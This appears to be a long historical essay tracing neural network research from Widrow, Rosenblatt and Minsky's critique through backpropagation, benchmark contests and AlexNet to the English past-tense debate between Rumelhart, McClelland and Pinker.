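Widrow's group at Stanford had built networks of up to 1,000 adjustable weights, using resistors that changed as metal plated onto them. They knew that a second adjustable layer would do far more, and some of their procedures for training one worked on small examples. Despite repeated attempts, Widrow told Olazaran, they never found a general rule. Around 1965 he found that his learning rule worked very well for antennas that adjusted themselves to ignore interference, and he turned to that problem instead. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used related methods to clean up signals on telephone lines, and the rule came to be widely used in modems.

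The group at Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate organisation in nearby Menlo Park, began after Rosenblatt visited in about 1959. It used US Army money to build Minos, which held 6,600 adjustable weights in magnetic cores. In one early test, Minos had to sort 75 map symbols into 15 categories. It was still making about five mistakes per pass after 75 passes, when the slide projector broke. The group had no digital computer for simulating networks until 1964. Nils Nilsson, its main theorist, could not train more than one layer either.

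By 1966 Charles Rosen's group was running out of money. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it the symbolic programming language LISP, and turned to building Shakey, a robot that planned its movements with symbols. Peter Hart, who joined that year, thought the network approach "had intellectually run out of esteem". Rosen, who led the search for funds, took between a year and a half and two years to persuade ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund the robot, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew that his group had worked on them.

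Rosenblatt carried on. He planned a large perceptron named Tobermory that would see, hear and speak, but he never raised enough money to build it on the scale he wanted. He had taken part in a peace movement during the Korean War and could not get a security clearance, though the Navy still worked with him. He died in a sailing accident in 1971, which left nobody of his standing to answer the book.

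### Timing, money and machines

Two of the three groups had left by 1966, three years before *Perceptrons* came out, so its printed proofs cannot have driven them away. Minsky himself may have done so. He had published objections in 1961, and he and Rosenblatt were known for their public rows at conferences. He and Papert began work on the book after Papert reached MIT in 1963, and by about 1965 they were arguing widely against perceptrons. Minsky had also been a consultant to the SRI group. Network researchers of the time told Olazaran that these arguments had damaged network research well before the book was published.

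Funding also favoured symbolic AI. In 1963 ARPA granted MIT 2.2 million dollars for Project MAC, a computing project that included Minsky's AI group. For a decade from 1964, the agency supplied about three-quarters of American AI funding, and it preferred to concentrate its support, and therefore the computers, in a few centres. Koch and Peterson describe the government's grants in this period as huge and its oversight as light. Marvin Denicoff, who handled such projects at the Office of Naval Research, remembered having 40,000 or 50,000 dollars to offer where ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or millions. These figures may overstate the gap. Project MAC paid for much besides AI, and a colleague at Cornell recalled that Rosenblatt had once received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants, until Congress told the Pentagon to fund only research with direct military relevance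 and the money "melted like summer snow". But there was competition for funds, and Papert later admitted that it was part of his and Minsky's motive.

Olazaran's method commits him to a stronger claim. He holds that a scientific position comes to look technically superior only once a dispute has closed, so its superiority can't explain the outcome. He brings this principle to the evidence, and his own interviews count against it. Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson, sympathetic witnesses with no reason to flatter Minsky, all told him that they had wanted to train a second layer but could not.

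Early attempts to train networks with hidden units failed because the units were all-or-nothing. If a hidden unit receives 0.30 and its threshold is 0.50, raising one of its weights a little takes the total to 0.31 and the unit stays off. The output doesn't change, so the error doesn't show whether the adjustment was in the right direction. Backpropagation depends on units that respond smoothly, so that every small change in a weight affects the result. In 1962 Rosenblatt used the phrase "back-propagating error correction" for a procedure that sent corrections backwards through a perceptron, but he had no good theory of how to do this with all-or-nothing units.

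Slow computers were less of an obstacle to discovering how to train multilayer networks than to building useful ones. The symmetry-detecting network of 1986 had 17 adjustable parameters, including thresholds, and processed about 91,000 examples in training. At a handful of operations per parameter per example, training would have taken around ten million operations, or a couple of minutes on a large scientific computer of the early 1960s. Papert likewise argued in 1988 that researchers could easily have run the famous demonstrations in 1970. But a machine that read handwriting or recognised speech would have needed far more computing than anyone could have spared, which gave funders a sensible reason to look elsewhere even without Minsky's advice.

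The technical failure probably explains why Widrow and the SRI group stopped. Money and authority better explain why so few people tried again in the next decade, when the missing idea was close at hand.

### The revival

Research on neural networks never stopped altogether. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, and Stephen Grossberg in the United States continued through the 1970s, though their work was mostly closer to psychology and brain science than to AI.

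What brought in outsiders was a 1982 paper by John Hopfield, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology. He considered a network in which every pair of units has a link of the same weight in both directions, and borrowed a quantity from the physics of magnets, the energy

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \ne j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i \theta_i s_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 or 0. When one unit changes by $\Delta s_i$, the energy changes by $-\Delta s_i\,(\sum_j w_{ij} s_j - \theta_i)$. A unit turns on only if its input reaches its threshold and turns off only if it falls short, so the energy can never rise, and the network must eventually settle. If the weights place the low points of the energy at stored patterns, then a damaged version of a pattern will usually slide to the complete one. Others had done similar work, but physicists read Hopfield. In 1985 David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton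 and Terrence Sejnowski added controlled randomness to this kind of network, and the result, the Boltzmann machine, could train hidden units. Minsky and Papert's "sterile" extension had started to bear something.

The Parallel Distributed Processing group formed at the University of California, San Diego, in 1981. It brought together people who had kept working on networks, such as Hinton, and psychologists who had grown dissatisfied with the symbolic tradition they had worked in, such as David Rumelhart. Rumelhart told Olazaran that around 1970 he had taught courses on both *Perceptrons* and Minsky's collection of symbolic work, and had followed the symbolic approach. He returned to networks because he was struggling to model the loose, error-tolerant way people use background knowledge. The 1986 backpropagation paper gave the group a learning method for layered networks like Rosenblatt's.

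In 1970 a Finnish student, Seppo Linnainmaa, described the general method of finding derivatives by working backwards through a computation. Control engineers had used closely related calculations since the 1950s and 1960s. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, thought of using the method on neural networks. By his account, he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way round the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and Minsky wasn't interested. Minsky remembered the idea when Olazaran spoke to him, and called it trivial and "not a good discovery" because it learned slowly and could get stuck. Werbos's thesis committee steered him towards a respectable application, and his 1974 thesis used the method to forecast nationalism.

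Werbos suspects that his version of backpropagation reached the San Diego group by word of mouth, through an official who had reviewed one of his papers and later helped to fund them. Rumelhart flatly denied having heard of Werbos until well after publication, and nobody has produced a document that contradicts this. LeCun, who had found a variant independently, wrote in 1988 that "the concepts are new, if not the algorithm", which seems fair. Werbos had a way to compute derivatives, but Rumelhart and his colleagues showed that hidden units trained with it would learn useful features on their own, which made people want to use it.

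After backpropagation succeeded, people retold the story of 1969. They came to see the remark about sterility, a single sentence in a book of theorems, as the challenge that backpropagation had met, and *Perceptrons* as the book that had wrongly killed a field. Minsky and Papert changed their emphasis too. Papert, who had set out to show what perceptrons could not do, wrote in 1988 that more than half of the book reported surprising things they could do, and that AI researchers had appropriated it as proof that neural networks were universally bad. More recently, the talk *Perceptrons Revisited* (2015) examined what the book could teach deep learning researchers about the cycles of extinction that had struck neural network research before.

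Minsky and Papert did not concede the technical argument in 1988. They now objected that the new demonstrations solved only toy problems, and that no theory showed the method would still work on problems of realistic size. Backpropagation's supporters had no such theory. They eventually responded by trying the method with much more data and computing power.

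## Why learned representations took over

Neural networks were revived in 1986, but most of the field did not adopt them until about 25 years later. Symbolic AI lost its lead near the start of that period, mostly to statistical methods that worked by counting. An explanation therefore has to cover both why hand-written rules declined around 1990 and why neural networks overtook other ways of learning after 2012.

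### The end of open grants

In the early 1980s DARPA (formerly ARPA) still funded AI much as it had in the 1960s. Groups at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT received grants of two or three million dollars with few conditions. According to a history DARPA commissioned, quoted by Koch and Peterson, managers who could not follow the research judged it by the speaker's "body language, perspiration, and nervousness". Grant holders had an understanding that they would not embarrass one another in front of the manager. Feigenbaum recalled that his group knew almost nothing about the military, so DARPA's staff threw out its explanations of the work's military value and wrote their own.

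During the expert-system boom, companies sold programs that failed on cases just outside their rules, along with very expensive workstations built to run the LISP language. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes how the market collapsed when cheap personal computers arrived. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Companies kept writing rule-based software under the name "business logic", but such programs had not grown into something more general, as promised.

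Accounts differ on how badly universities suffered. Koch and Peterson write that researchers fled to industry, whereas *Between the Booms* reports no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established staff left in large numbers. Both report that grants became scarce, which hurt students and junior researchers most.

### Speech recognition as a contest

Speech recognition had a bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline and added, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor." The field got little money for most of the next fifteen years. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed funding it through a competition, so that grants would not depend on trust. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the most accurate would win the grant, and all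 would have to share their methods.

This arrangement became known as benchmarking. A benchmark combines a task, a shared dataset and a score. In speech, the usual score is the error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "show all ships near Hawaii" and the program writes "show tall ships in Hawaii", two of the five words are wrong, so the error rate is 40%. Both mistakes count equally, even if one matters more to the listener.

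Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987. It had two entrants, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon and a statistical one from the company BBN. The statistical system won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical system won again, this time by a wide margin.

BBN's program used a hidden Markov model. Recognisers of this kind look for the words that most probably produced a recording, and rank each candidate by

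$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{words}) \times P(\text{words}).$$

In statistical speech recognition, a hidden Markov model estimates how well a sequence of words fits a recording. It treats a word as a chain of states, each of which tends to produce certain sounds. At every instant there is some chance of staying in the same state and some chance of moving on, so the model can match slow speech by staying longer in each state. N-gram counts from ordinary text are used to estimate how likely the words themselves are. Suppose a recording fits "I ate" and "I eight" equally well. If "I" is followed 30 times by "ate" and once by "eight" in the text, the program ranks "ate" thirty times as likely, without needing a rule about verbs.

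IBM's speech recognition group had been working this way since the 1970s. Most of its text came from 100 million words of legal documents that the company had typed into computers for its defense in antitrust cases. By 1984 the group's system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, although each sentence took a mainframe all night. The group's director, Fred Jelinek, joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. In the late 1980s the group applied the same approach to translation. It counted how words corresponded in the French and English records of the Canadian parliament, and used counts of English alone to choose the most natural wording. By about 1992 statistical methods had also replaced hand-written rules for analyzing sentence structure.

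The main advantage of statistical methods such as n-gram models was that they improved without anyone having to understand why. Doubling the amount of text gave better estimates with almost no extra labour, while a rule-based system needed a person to write each new rule. But n-gram counts still treated words as unrelated symbols, so distributed representations had very little to do with the success of learned methods over hand-written rules.

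### Neural networks on the margin

Neural networks had one commercial success in the 1990s. LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used 9,298 handwritten digits from postal codes to develop a network that read them, and in 1996 the technology went into cheque-reading machines. Most researchers still preferred other methods. One French researcher recalled that when LeCun visited his laboratory, somebody had to volunteer to have lunch with him. Cardon and colleagues date the low point from 1995 to 2007, when conferences rejected papers on neural networks and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research was almost the only body supporting the research.

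Part of the objection was mathematical. Training a support vector machine, the most popular rival, means minimising a convex error function, which is shaped like a single bowl. The error halfway between any two settings is never larger than the average of the errors at those settings, so if no small change reduces the error, no larger change will either.

Neural networks fail this test. In the small network that illustrated backpropagation earlier, the incoming and outgoing weights were both 1 for hidden unit A and both −1 for hidden unit B, and the error was 0.075. If A and B exchange their weights, the network behaves exactly as before, so the error is still 0.075. Halfway between these two settings, every weight is 0. The output is 0.5 for every input, and the error is 0.125.

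Training a neural network meant optimizing a non-convex function, so nobody could guarantee that it would find the best weights. Supporters of rival methods often raised this at conferences. In 2007, after the main machine-learning conference turned down their papers, the network researchers hired buses to take its participants to a separate session at a Vancouver hotel. In his talk there, LeCun asked who was afraid of non-convex functions and argued that when a method works in practice without a theoretical guarantee, the theory is inadequate. This was a good point, but in 2007 there was still little evidence that neural networks worked well in practice.

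Stronger evidence came from speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a summer at Microsoft applying neural networks to transcription, and within months they matched a system that the company had been developing for over a decade. Another of his students took the method to Google, which soon put it into Android phones.

### ImageNet

ImageNet was much larger than earlier computer vision benchmarks. Fei-Fei Li's group had built it by paying thousands of people over the internet to label photographs, and from 2010 the group ran a yearly contest with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image and was marked wrong only if all five were incorrect. The best entry had an error rate of about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011.

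Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton described the network now known as AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, it had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. The runner-up did no better than the previous year's winner, which suggests that the older approach had stalled. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million images. A single network without that extra training had an error rate of about 18%.

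AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design LeCun developed in the 1980s. Each unit in its first layer takes input from a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which requires 363 weights, and the network uses the same 363 weights at every position in the image. A unit connected to the entire image would need about 150,000. Because the weights are shared, a network that learns to detect an edge on the left can also detect one on the right. Rosenblatt's perceptron could not do this with its squares. AlexNet had 96 such sets of weights in its first layer and 60 million weights in total, and it trained for five or six days on two graphics processors made for video games.

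The rest of the contest changed quickly. Almost all the teams were using convolutional networks by 2014, when the winning error was below 7%.

### Translation and language

Translation followed within four years. In 2014 Sutskever and colleagues at Google trained one network to turn a sentence into a vector and another to turn the vector into a sentence in a different language. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio found that encoding a long sentence as one vector lost too much information, so they let the second network draw on different source words for each word it produced, a method that became known as attention. In 2016 Google replaced the statistical system behind Google Translate with a neural network. It reported that the network made 60% fewer errors on average when people compared the two systems' translations of simple, isolated sentences side by side.

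The method replaced this time was also learned, and it descended from IBM's counting methods. Translation had thus moved from rules to counts, and then from counts to vectors.

After the transformer appeared in 2017, a single network could be useful for many language tasks. Researchers trained it to predict words in a large body of text, then adjusted it for each task. In 2018 a group at New York University and elsewhere released GLUE, a benchmark that averaged scores on nine tests of language understanding. Models passed its estimate of human performance within about a year, and its designers replaced it with a harder version. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, could translate or answer questions when given a few examples in its input, without further training. By then hardly any leading language system relied mainly on hand-written grammar rules or on counts of words and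 phrases.

### Two studies that counted papers

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and analyzed 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for words associated with five approaches, estimated the rate at which papers on each appeared, and looked for statistically significant shifts in that rate.

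Before 2012, different approaches were popular at different times. Decision trees and Bayesian networks, which represent beliefs as linked probabilities, were popular in the early 1990s, followed by support vector machines in the middle of the decade and more flexible Bayesian models in the 2000s. In 2013 the rate for deep learning, as people now called training networks with many layers, rose sharply, while the rates for the other approaches stayed level.

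In a fast-growing field, a method's share of papers shrinks if its output stays level. If a method keeps producing 500 papers a year while the total rises from 2,000 to 10,000, its share falls from 25% to 5%. Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture", which describes the shares fairly but wrongly suggests that people stopped working on everything else. Their list of conferences omits ICLR, which LeCun, Bengio and others founded in 2013 for deep learning, so it probably understates the rise of neural networks. It also omits IJCAI, one of the two general AI conferences of the symbolic era, so it probably understates work on rules and logic.

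*Neurons spike back*, the English version of a study by Cardon and colleagues, covered a longer period. It used the Web of Science, a database of publications from all the sciences. It took the 100 authors cited most in 27,656 papers that mention "artificial intelligence" and linked those who were often cited together. These 100 authors formed two clusters. One contained McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon, along with critics such as Dreyfus and Brooks, because papers often cite opponents together as well as allies. The other contained Rumelhart, LeCun and Hinton, along with statisticians such as Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik, the inventor of support vector machines.

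They then collected 106,278 papers with connectionist keywords and 65,522 with symbolic ones, and compared the number of cited publications in each group for every period from 1935 to 2005. Connectionist work led in the 1940s and 1950s, symbolic work led from the 1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work led again from the mid-1990s.

That last date conflicts with the rest of their evidence. They place networks at a low point from 1995, and a computer-vision researcher they interviewed called those years a colossal winter, when almost nobody could get networks to work. The keyword searches probably explain much of the difference. "Artificial neural network" is common in engineering and chemistry papers, whose authors used small networks to fit curves to data and took no part in arguments about intelligence. The search for words beginning with "backprop" also finds papers about signals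 that travel backwards in real nerve cells. On the symbolic side, "minimax" finds many statistics papers and "lisp" finds papers on speech therapy, while the search can miss papers on semantic networks or automated reasoning. The researchers also collected the papers in 2018, after the deep learning boom had multiplied citations to 1990s work on networks. The study is more reliable on the long symbolic lead, where its counts agree with people's recollections, than on the date when that lead ended.

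### Results and sceptics

The simplest explanation for the shift is that neural networks began to outperform other methods and researchers noticed. The timing supports this. The winning ImageNet error rate fell by two or three points the year before AlexNet and by ten points with AlexNet, and the number of deep learning papers rose sharply the year after.

According to one of Cardon and colleagues' interviewees, senior vision researchers at the announcement objected that the method would not work for recognising objects in harder settings. But within two years, Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley had used a similar network to find and outline objects in cluttered scenes, and had beaten the best earlier score by more than 30%.

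Networks had produced good results before 2012, but those had persuaded few people. In 2007, LeCun had results showing that networks outperformed support vector machines, and the speech results of 2009 convinced companies more than academics. The 2012 ImageNet result was different partly because the gap was larger and partly because vision researchers had set the test. They had spent years on ImageNet and had accepted its score as the measure of progress, so they could not easily say that the contest was unfair or that the winners had chosen the data to suit themselves.

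### An old method and new machines

Li asked LeCun at the announcement whether these models were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun replied, with some satisfaction, that they were exactly the same. Koch and Peterson similarly write that deep learning took over "not because of any major intellectual advancement" but because it gained more than other methods from large datasets and faster computing. By their count, LeCun's 1989 network had 10,000 weights. AlexNet had about six thousand times as many.

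Graphics processors made the growth possible. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications, none of which depends on another, so a graphics processor can do thousands of them at once. Chains of rules like MYCIN's are much harder to divide up, because the program has to establish whether an organism is a streptococcus before it can apply the next rule. In 2009 researchers at Stanford reported that graphics processors could train networks up to 70 times faster than ordinary processors.

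Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that an idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and that people later mistake this for proof that the idea was better. Ordinary processors suited step-by-step programs, which helped symbolic AI and held back neural networks for decades, until the video game industry funded the development of graphics processors, which suited them. In one of the paper's examples, Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in 2012, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

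This account explains well why networks won in 2012 and not in 1992, but ideas also contributed. AlexNet's designers used units that output their total if it is positive and zero if it is negative. In the 1986 procedure, each layer multiplies the returning error signal by a slope of at most one quarter, so after seven hidden layers the signal is at least 16,000 times weaker unless large weights make up for it. The newer units have a slope of 1 whenever they are active. A smaller test network with these units reached the same error six times as fast as one with units of an older type. The designers also switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers on each training step, so that no unit could rely on particular others. They wrote that without this, the network learned its training images too closely and did worse on new ones.

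Koch and Peterson cite the engineer Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader in 2022 and concluded that little had changed in broad outline. But in the same exercise, Karpathy cut the old network's errors by about 60% using modern training techniques, with the same data and a network of roughly the same size. Koch and Peterson also call the transformer and learning from unlabelled text transformative innovations, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that ideas mattered little. It is fairer to say that large machines and datasets were necessary, that many modest ideas made them usable, and that no new theory of intelligence was involved.

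Hooker's account is also harder to apply to the decline of rule-based systems, because hidden Markov models outperformed them on the same ordinary computers.

### What a score rewards

A benchmark that measures only accuracy does not show whether anyone can explain a program's answers or how much data the program needed. Machine learning papers used to include learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose one method gets 90% right after a thousand examples and never does better than 92%, while another gets 70% right after a thousand and 98% after a million. A learning curve shows that the first method is better with little data and the second with a lot, but a table of final scores shows only the second method's advantage. Koch and Peterson found that such tables largely replaced the curves, and that a record score became almost a condition of publication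 at the main conferences.

The University of Chicago's *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning* reports Koch's view that the way a field judges past work also steers its future work. If a career depends on beating the current record, the safest project is a small improvement to the method that holds it. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of Koch's paper with Peterson, describes the relation between benchmarking and large networks as a "symbiosis". Scores rewarded accuracy, which large networks were best at, and reviewers had little except scores to judge the networks by because nobody could see how they worked. This account is more convincing than the 2024 version, in which benchmarking mainly created the conditions for large networks to succeed.

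Prediction without explanation has drawbacks. Koch and Peterson's example is AlphaFold, which effectively solved its prediction task, but biologists have learned little from it about how a protein folds.

Competition for benchmark scores, though, favours neural networks only where there is a lot of data. Benchmarks were in use for 25 years before AlexNet, and for most of that time several families of methods had similar scores. In 2017 sociologists held a contest to predict how the lives of children in a long-running study had turned out, and complex learning methods did hardly better than simple statistical methods because the data were too sparse.

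Benchmark scores also reduced the field's long-standing quarrels, which no other institution had managed to do. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) argues that this happened because people who disagreed about what intelligence is could still agree on who had made fewer mistakes. Mark Liberman, a linguist who knew the early contests well, recalled that researchers first resented being graded like schoolchildren, then began testing themselves as often as they could because testing was as addictive as gambling. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book on the subject, accepts nearly every ethical complaint against benchmarks but still calls their success in driving progress undeniable.

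Benchmark scores are weaker evidence of a model's abilities now than they were in 1987, partly because language models train on so much text that it may include the test questions. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines the benchmarks that companies choose to highlight, and finds that many of their designers claim to measure general reasoning or knowledge but mostly test science and mathematics. It concludes that these scores now serve marketing more than measurement.

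### Company money

Google founded its Brain laboratory in 2011 and hired Hinton soon after AlexNet. Facebook hired LeCun in 2013, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. By Koch and Peterson's figures, the US government spent over 6 billion dollars on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least 20 billion. A scientist at Apple told them that companies kept enlarging networks instead of looking for new ideas because more data and computing would improve the score at least a little, whereas nobody could promise a breakthrough. Companies and a few universities also supplied many of the datasets that other researchers used. A researcher who had tracked datasets from some 400 institutions told AIhub that about 12 of those institutions accounted for half or more of all use.

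Most of this money arrived after 2012, so it can't have caused the shift to neural networks, but it may well explain why the shift was so complete. A university group with a promising alternative would have had to match results that cost millions of dollars to produce, and neural networks gave companies an obvious use for the data and computers they already had.

In the 1980s, companies and DARPA put large sums into expert systems, including about a billion dollars for DARPA's computing programme, but the method still collapsed when it disappointed its customers. Spending can crowd out rivals for some years, but it did not save a method that had stopped improving. Neural networks kept improving as they grew, as one would expect from Sutton's essay on general methods.

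### Whether it was a paradigm shift

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call the two approaches paradigms in the passage that Avigad quotes, and many others have called the events of 2012 a paradigm shift. The phrase comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn thought that a mature science normally works within a paradigm, a set of shared examples from which researchers learn which puzzles are worth solving and what a solution looks like. When puzzles that researchers can't solve pile up, the field enters a crisis, and a new paradigm may replace the old one. Supporters of the two paradigms then have trouble settling the matter by argument because they disagree about what a good answer is.

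The failure of expert systems looks like a crisis, and the new approach grew up at the edge of the field and started its own conference. Researchers also disagreed about standards. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, accepting a prize for older work, compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody understood why it worked. LeCun answered that refusing to use such methods was like looking for lost keys only under the streetlight.

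The best evidence comes from *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025), which followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who had been active in the top machine-learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. It measured how much each scientist's new work overlapped with their earlier work. Scientists who had been successful, or who belonged to established teams, changed direction more slowly, as Kuhn expected of established scientists. Those who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers but were cited less after 2012. Some of this citation gap may reflect who chose to switch rather than the effect of switching. The study covers the move from statistical learning to deep learning rather than the move away from symbolic AI, since most symbolic researchers did not publish at those conferences.

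The reasons against calling it a paradigm shift are at least as good. Kuhn's account requires a shared paradigm to overthrow, and AI didn't have one. Koch and Peterson describe the symbolic era as a set of rival schools that could not agree on what they were studying, and the field was even more divided in the 1990s. Neural networks were also among the oldest ideas in AI. And in 2012 AlexNet beat its rivals by the standards they already used, so nobody had to adopt new ones to see that it had won.

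The shift also probably did not come from one community changing its mind. Neural network researchers had long avoided the label "AI" and met separately. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee, but few were interested. After 2012 the public and companies began to call neural network research AI. Michael Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher, remarked that the research programme of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, now dominated under a name that McCarthy had invented (partly, McCarthy later said, to avoid having to deal with Wiener). The AAAI's 2025 survey suggests that many symbolic researchers never changed their views.

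Kuhn's idea fits 1987 better, when DARPA began paying for accuracy on recordings that no team had heard. This changed what counted as a good result in speech research, and the rest of AI gradually adopted the same standard. Campolo compares the work that followed, in which researchers accepted a benchmark and competed to improve on it, to Kuhn's normal science. The linguists who lost out had wanted to know how people use and understand language, which DARPA's evaluations did not test.

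## Whether a network can learn the English past tense

The speech contests rewarded programs for making fewer mistakes. Psychologists who model how people learn language also test whether a model makes the same mistakes that people make. Since 1986 they have argued over one small case, how English speakers form past tenses such as "walked" from "walk" and "went" from "go".

### Went, goed, went

English has about 180 irregular verbs, and the rest add -ed. Children begin with a handful of past tenses, most of them irregular, such as "came", "got" and "went", and usually get them right. Then they start to say "goed" and "comed", sometimes in the same conversation as "went", and the errors take years to disappear. Adults don't say "goed", so children can't be copying it. In 1958 Jean Berko showed that children also put endings on invented words. For example, a child who learns "rick" as a verb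 will tend to say "ricked" for the past tense. Many linguists and psychologists took this as proof that children work out a rule and at first apply it too widely. If a network without rules went through the same stages, that conclusion would no longer follow.

### A network with no rule in it

*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) describes a network trained to produce past tenses. The paper compares the past tense to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular shape, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, and the rule isn't stored anywhere in the wax.

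The network had 460 input units, 460 output units and no hidden units. It learned by Rosenblatt's method of correcting the weights after each error. Its units had no order, so it could not represent a word as a first sound, a second sound and so on. Rumelhart and McClelland instead split each word into overlapping triples of sounds. With # for the edge of a word, "came" becomes #-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-#. English has more than 42,000 possible triples, and a unit for each would have required about two billion weights. So they made each unit stand for a triple of properties, such as a stop consonant, then a vowel, then a nasal. Both "came" and "game" turn that unit on, so what the network learns about one affects the other.

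Rumelhart and McClelland used a toy network to explain how one set of weights can hold both a rule and an exception. Each input turns on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 and 8, so 2-5-7 becomes 2-5-8. The one exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same. In simplified figures, output unit 8 could have weights of +5 from input 7, −5 from input 8, and −3 each from inputs 1 and 4. It turns on if the weights from the active inputs add up to more than zero.

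| Input | Total at output unit 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2-5-7 | 5 | On, as the rule requires |
| 1-5-7 | 5 − 3 = 2 | On, as the rule requires |
| 2-4-7 | 5 − 3 = 2 | On, as the rule requires |
| 1-4-7 | 5 − 3 − 3 = −1 | Off, as the exception requires |

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the toy network on the exception and one regular pattern, and it did well on both. Then they trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten passes it was applying the rule to the exception, because 17 of the 18 patterns followed the rule. After 40 passes it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, but after 500 it nearly always got it right.

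They trained the full network in a similar order. It began with ten very common verbs, eight irregular and two regular ("look" and "live"), and went through them ten times. They then added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular, and the network went through all 420 another 190 times. When the new verbs were added, it got worse at the common irregular ones, and for about 20 passes it favoured forms like "gived" over "gave". By the end it made almost no errors on the 420. Some of its finer errors also matched children's. For example, it regularised verbs like "blow" most and verbs like "catch" least.

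The test used 86 rarer verbs that the network had never seen. The network got over 90% of the output units right, and almost 85% for irregular verbs, compared with 50% for guessing. A harder test let it produce any string of sounds. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, it produced only the right form. For 12 it produced the right form alongside a wrong one, for six only wrong forms, and for the last six nothing definite. The wrong forms included "membled" for "mailed". For the 14 irregular verbs it mostly produced forms such as "catched" and "digged", but it also produced "wept" and "clung".

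### Pinker and Prince's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied at length in 1988 in *On Language and Connectionism*. They admired how explicit the model was, and they thought language was the right place to test connectionism because rule-based theories had explained so much there. But they concluded that the model was wrong about both adults and children.

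Pinker and Prince counted 24 of the 72 new regular verbs, or 33%, as failures, including 12 for which the network gave both the right form and a wrong one. Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that the children Berko tested gave the regular past of invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince answered that such experiments underestimate children, who in any case eventually master the regular past. No adult hesitates between "kid" and "kidded" as the past of "kid", or fails to produce a past tense for "jump". Their count is fairer for a model of adult speech, and the network had seen each of 336 regular verbs at least 190 times before the test.

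The encoding could not distinguish some words. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *albal* means "straight" and *albalbal* means "ramrod straight", but both contain the same triples (#al, alb, lba, bal and al#). "Slit" and "silt" have no triple in common, although they differ only in the order of two sounds, and sounds often swap places in this way as a language changes ("bird" was once "brid"). The network could also learn to reverse every word as easily as to copy it, though no language forms words by reversing them.

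Pinker and Prince's most damaging point was that the network began to make childlike errors just as the share of regular verbs in its training list jumped from 20% to 80%. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended the jump by arguing that children learn the most common verbs first and then quickly acquire many more. But when Pinker and Prince checked records of children's speech, they found that regular verbs made up about half of the children's verbs at every stage, with no rise before the errors began. Plurals were also hard to explain this way. Most common nouns are regular from the start, so a jump in regular nouns can't explain why a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots".

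### A rule and a memory

Pinker and Prince proposed that memory stores irregular past tenses one by one, while a rule can add -ed to any verb. Marcus (2003) calls open-ended rules like this algebraic, because the stem works like a variable in an equation. When memory supplies a past tense, it blocks the rule. A child says "goed" after learning the rule but before reliably remembering "went".

In 1992 Marcus, Pinker and colleagues examined more than 11,000 irregular past tenses from 83 children and found that typically only about 2.5% were overregularized, as in "goed". This fits the theory that children usually recall the irregular form from memory and apply the regular rule when memory fails. It fits the 1986 network less well, because for a time that network produced the wrong forms of verbs it had already learned more strongly than the correct ones.

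Much of the other evidence for the theory comes from differences between regular and irregular verbs. Irregular verbs behave as if people memorise them. The ten most common verbs in English are all irregular, and the rarer ones survive mainly in families that sound alike, such as "sing", "ring" and "spring". A rare irregular past tense can also sound odd even when the verb itself does not, as with "forwent" and "forgo". The past tense of a rare regular verb sounds no odder than the verb, as with "prescinded" and "prescind".

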